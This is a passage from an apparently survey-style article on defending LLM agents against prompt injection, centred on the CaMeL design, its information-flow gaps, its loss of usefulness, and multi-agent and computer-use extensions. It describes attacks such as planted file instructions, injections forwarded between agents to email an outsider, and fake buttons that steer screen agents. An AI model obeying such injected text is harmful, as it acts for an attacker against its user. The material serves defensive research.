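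Rando and colleagues acknowledge that small problems can give a false sense of security. Real systems combine a model with filters and user monitoring, and an attacker may target the connections between these parts. The findings about tense and politeness came from studying the real problem directly. They would keep both kinds of research, but want each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it accordingly.

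### Where a narrow certificate is enough

Narrow certificates suit this approach because other people can check them. A single counterexample disproved the theorem behind Certified Semantic Smoothing, and finding it didn't require running the model.

They are also useful when an attacker controls only a small part of the input. Suppose a shop's software inserts a six-digit order number into an otherwise fixed prompt. A customer can enter only a million different values, so an evaluator can test them all. If the software rejects everything else and the model always gives the same output for the same input, the result is a complete proof for that prompt. Testing every input would be impossible if the number were replaced with a 20-token free-text field.

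Erase-and-check could similarly protect a filter that looks for a known scam message, if spammers add no more than 20 tokens and don't otherwise change the message. This case is weaker than the order number because the shop's software enforces the limit on what a customer can enter, while nothing stops a spammer from rewording the scam.

### Limiting what hostile text can cause

An agent that uses tools reads emails, files and web pages, and an attacker may have written any amount of that text. A certificate that covers only a few changed tokens is therefore little help. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which assumes no limit on the attacker's text and restricts what that text can make the agent do.

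Take an example from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, in which a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. Going by the account of CaMeL's parts in Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would work like this:

1. A privileged language model reads the request and writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the payee and amount, and makes the payment. This model never sees the file's contents.
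2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined language model, which has no access to tools, reads the file and returns the payee and amount. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may read them.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, which allows or refuses the call based on its arguments and their labels.

Suppose the file also contains an instruction to change the account password. The program has no step for that, and the model that wrote the program never reads the instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. If $u$ is the user's request and $t$ is all the untrusted text that the agent reads, then

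$$\mathrm{calls}(u,t)\in\mathrm{Plan}(u)\qquad\text{for every text }t.$$

Here $\mathrm{calls}(u,t)$ is the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes, and $\mathrm{Plan}(u)$ contains the sequences that the program allows. The formula has no radius. It also makes no assumption about how the quarantined model reacts to hostile text, so a cleverer injection doesn't weaken it.

Text in the file could still make the quarantined model return the wrong payee, whom the program would then pay. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, so the policy has to, perhaps by allowing payments only to people the user has approved. Hostile text can also make a summary false without causing a forbidden tool call.

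Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years. He isn't entirely neutral, because he proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model in 2023.

### What CaMeL has to trust

CaMeL trusts the user, the system message and the output of some tools. It therefore offers no protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. If a user copies a stranger's email into the request, CaMeL trusts the email too.

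Ma and colleagues describe CaMeL as structurally immune to reworded injections, but only if its policies are correctly specified.

CaMeL's interpreter has to track every value's origin, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in how it does this. Suppose a variable labelled public starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable stays labelled public, even though its value reveals something about the balance. Another leak comes from a loop that restarts failed runs. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough restarts can reveal all of it.

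These gaps may be hard to exploit in practice because an attacker can't write CaMeL's program, but they show that the implementation falls short of the design. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no proof of soundness and that its developers called formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

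Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents and proved its guarantee in Lean, which checks proofs by computer. Roughly, the guarantee is that changing untrusted inputs can't affect the probabilities of protected outcomes, except by stopping the program from finishing. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which test agents against planted injections, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Those two successes don't necessarily contradict the guarantee, since the language lets a programmer explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted.

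### The loss of usefulness

Reports of CaMeL's task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other agents. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing design, found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was present. CaMeL also used more than twice as many tokens as two other defences that restrict an agent's actions. That test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and CaMeL depends heavily on a model's ability to write a good program in advance.

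Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using an automated search that adapted the injections to each defended agent. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without security policies on AssetOpsBench, where several agents share industrial maintenance tasks. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policies halved its usefulness. Policies can do this by blocking legitimate actions along with attacks. When an agent is paying a bill, for example, a rule that refuses any payee named in a file stops both the attacker's payment and the genuine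 one.

Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments came from CaMeL having to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a file contains something unexpected, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without accounting for the change.

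Better planning wouldn't help with some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the untrusted text has to determine the agent's actions, which control-flow integrity forbids. Such tasks are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues' fixed attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 87.5% of them, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for two groups of more specific requests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works and found that most of the defences can't support such context-dependent tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who present this as a deliberate trade-off, in which agents become safer because they can no longer solve "arbitrary tasks".

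### Several agents, screens and checks before running

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill et al. asked such a group to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. An injection in the database could therefore make the third agent also email an outsider. They also prove that control-flow integrity fails in any such hierarchy that has an untrusted tool and in which some user request can make one agent pass a tool's output into another's instructions.

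The new version of CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the new version. With 949 attacked runs per model, the zero result can only limit each model's rate to about 0.4%, and only for these attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even with no defence, so the benchmark isn't a very hard test. The argument about the design is a better reason than these results to expect protection from new injections, but the implementation inherits the gap in CaMeL's tracking of skipped steps.

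Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a full plan with many alternative branches before the agent saw the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could use a fake button to send the agent down the wrong branch. Policies do little to prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tested extra checks, such as asking a second model to verify the target, and expect any such defence to work only some of the time.

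Proofs seem more practical for agents like CaMeL than for the language models inside them, because an agent's plan is a short program that is far easier to verify than a network with billions of parameters. CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines and five tool calls for AgentDojo, and 213 lines for computer use.

Nikolaou and colleagues use this to check the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL's own policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident before finishing". Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through them. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path so the language model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in a way that keeps possible violations but can block some safe plans. It can also use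 a language model to translate requirements from ordinary language into logic, but if the translation is wrong, the checker verifies the wrong rule.
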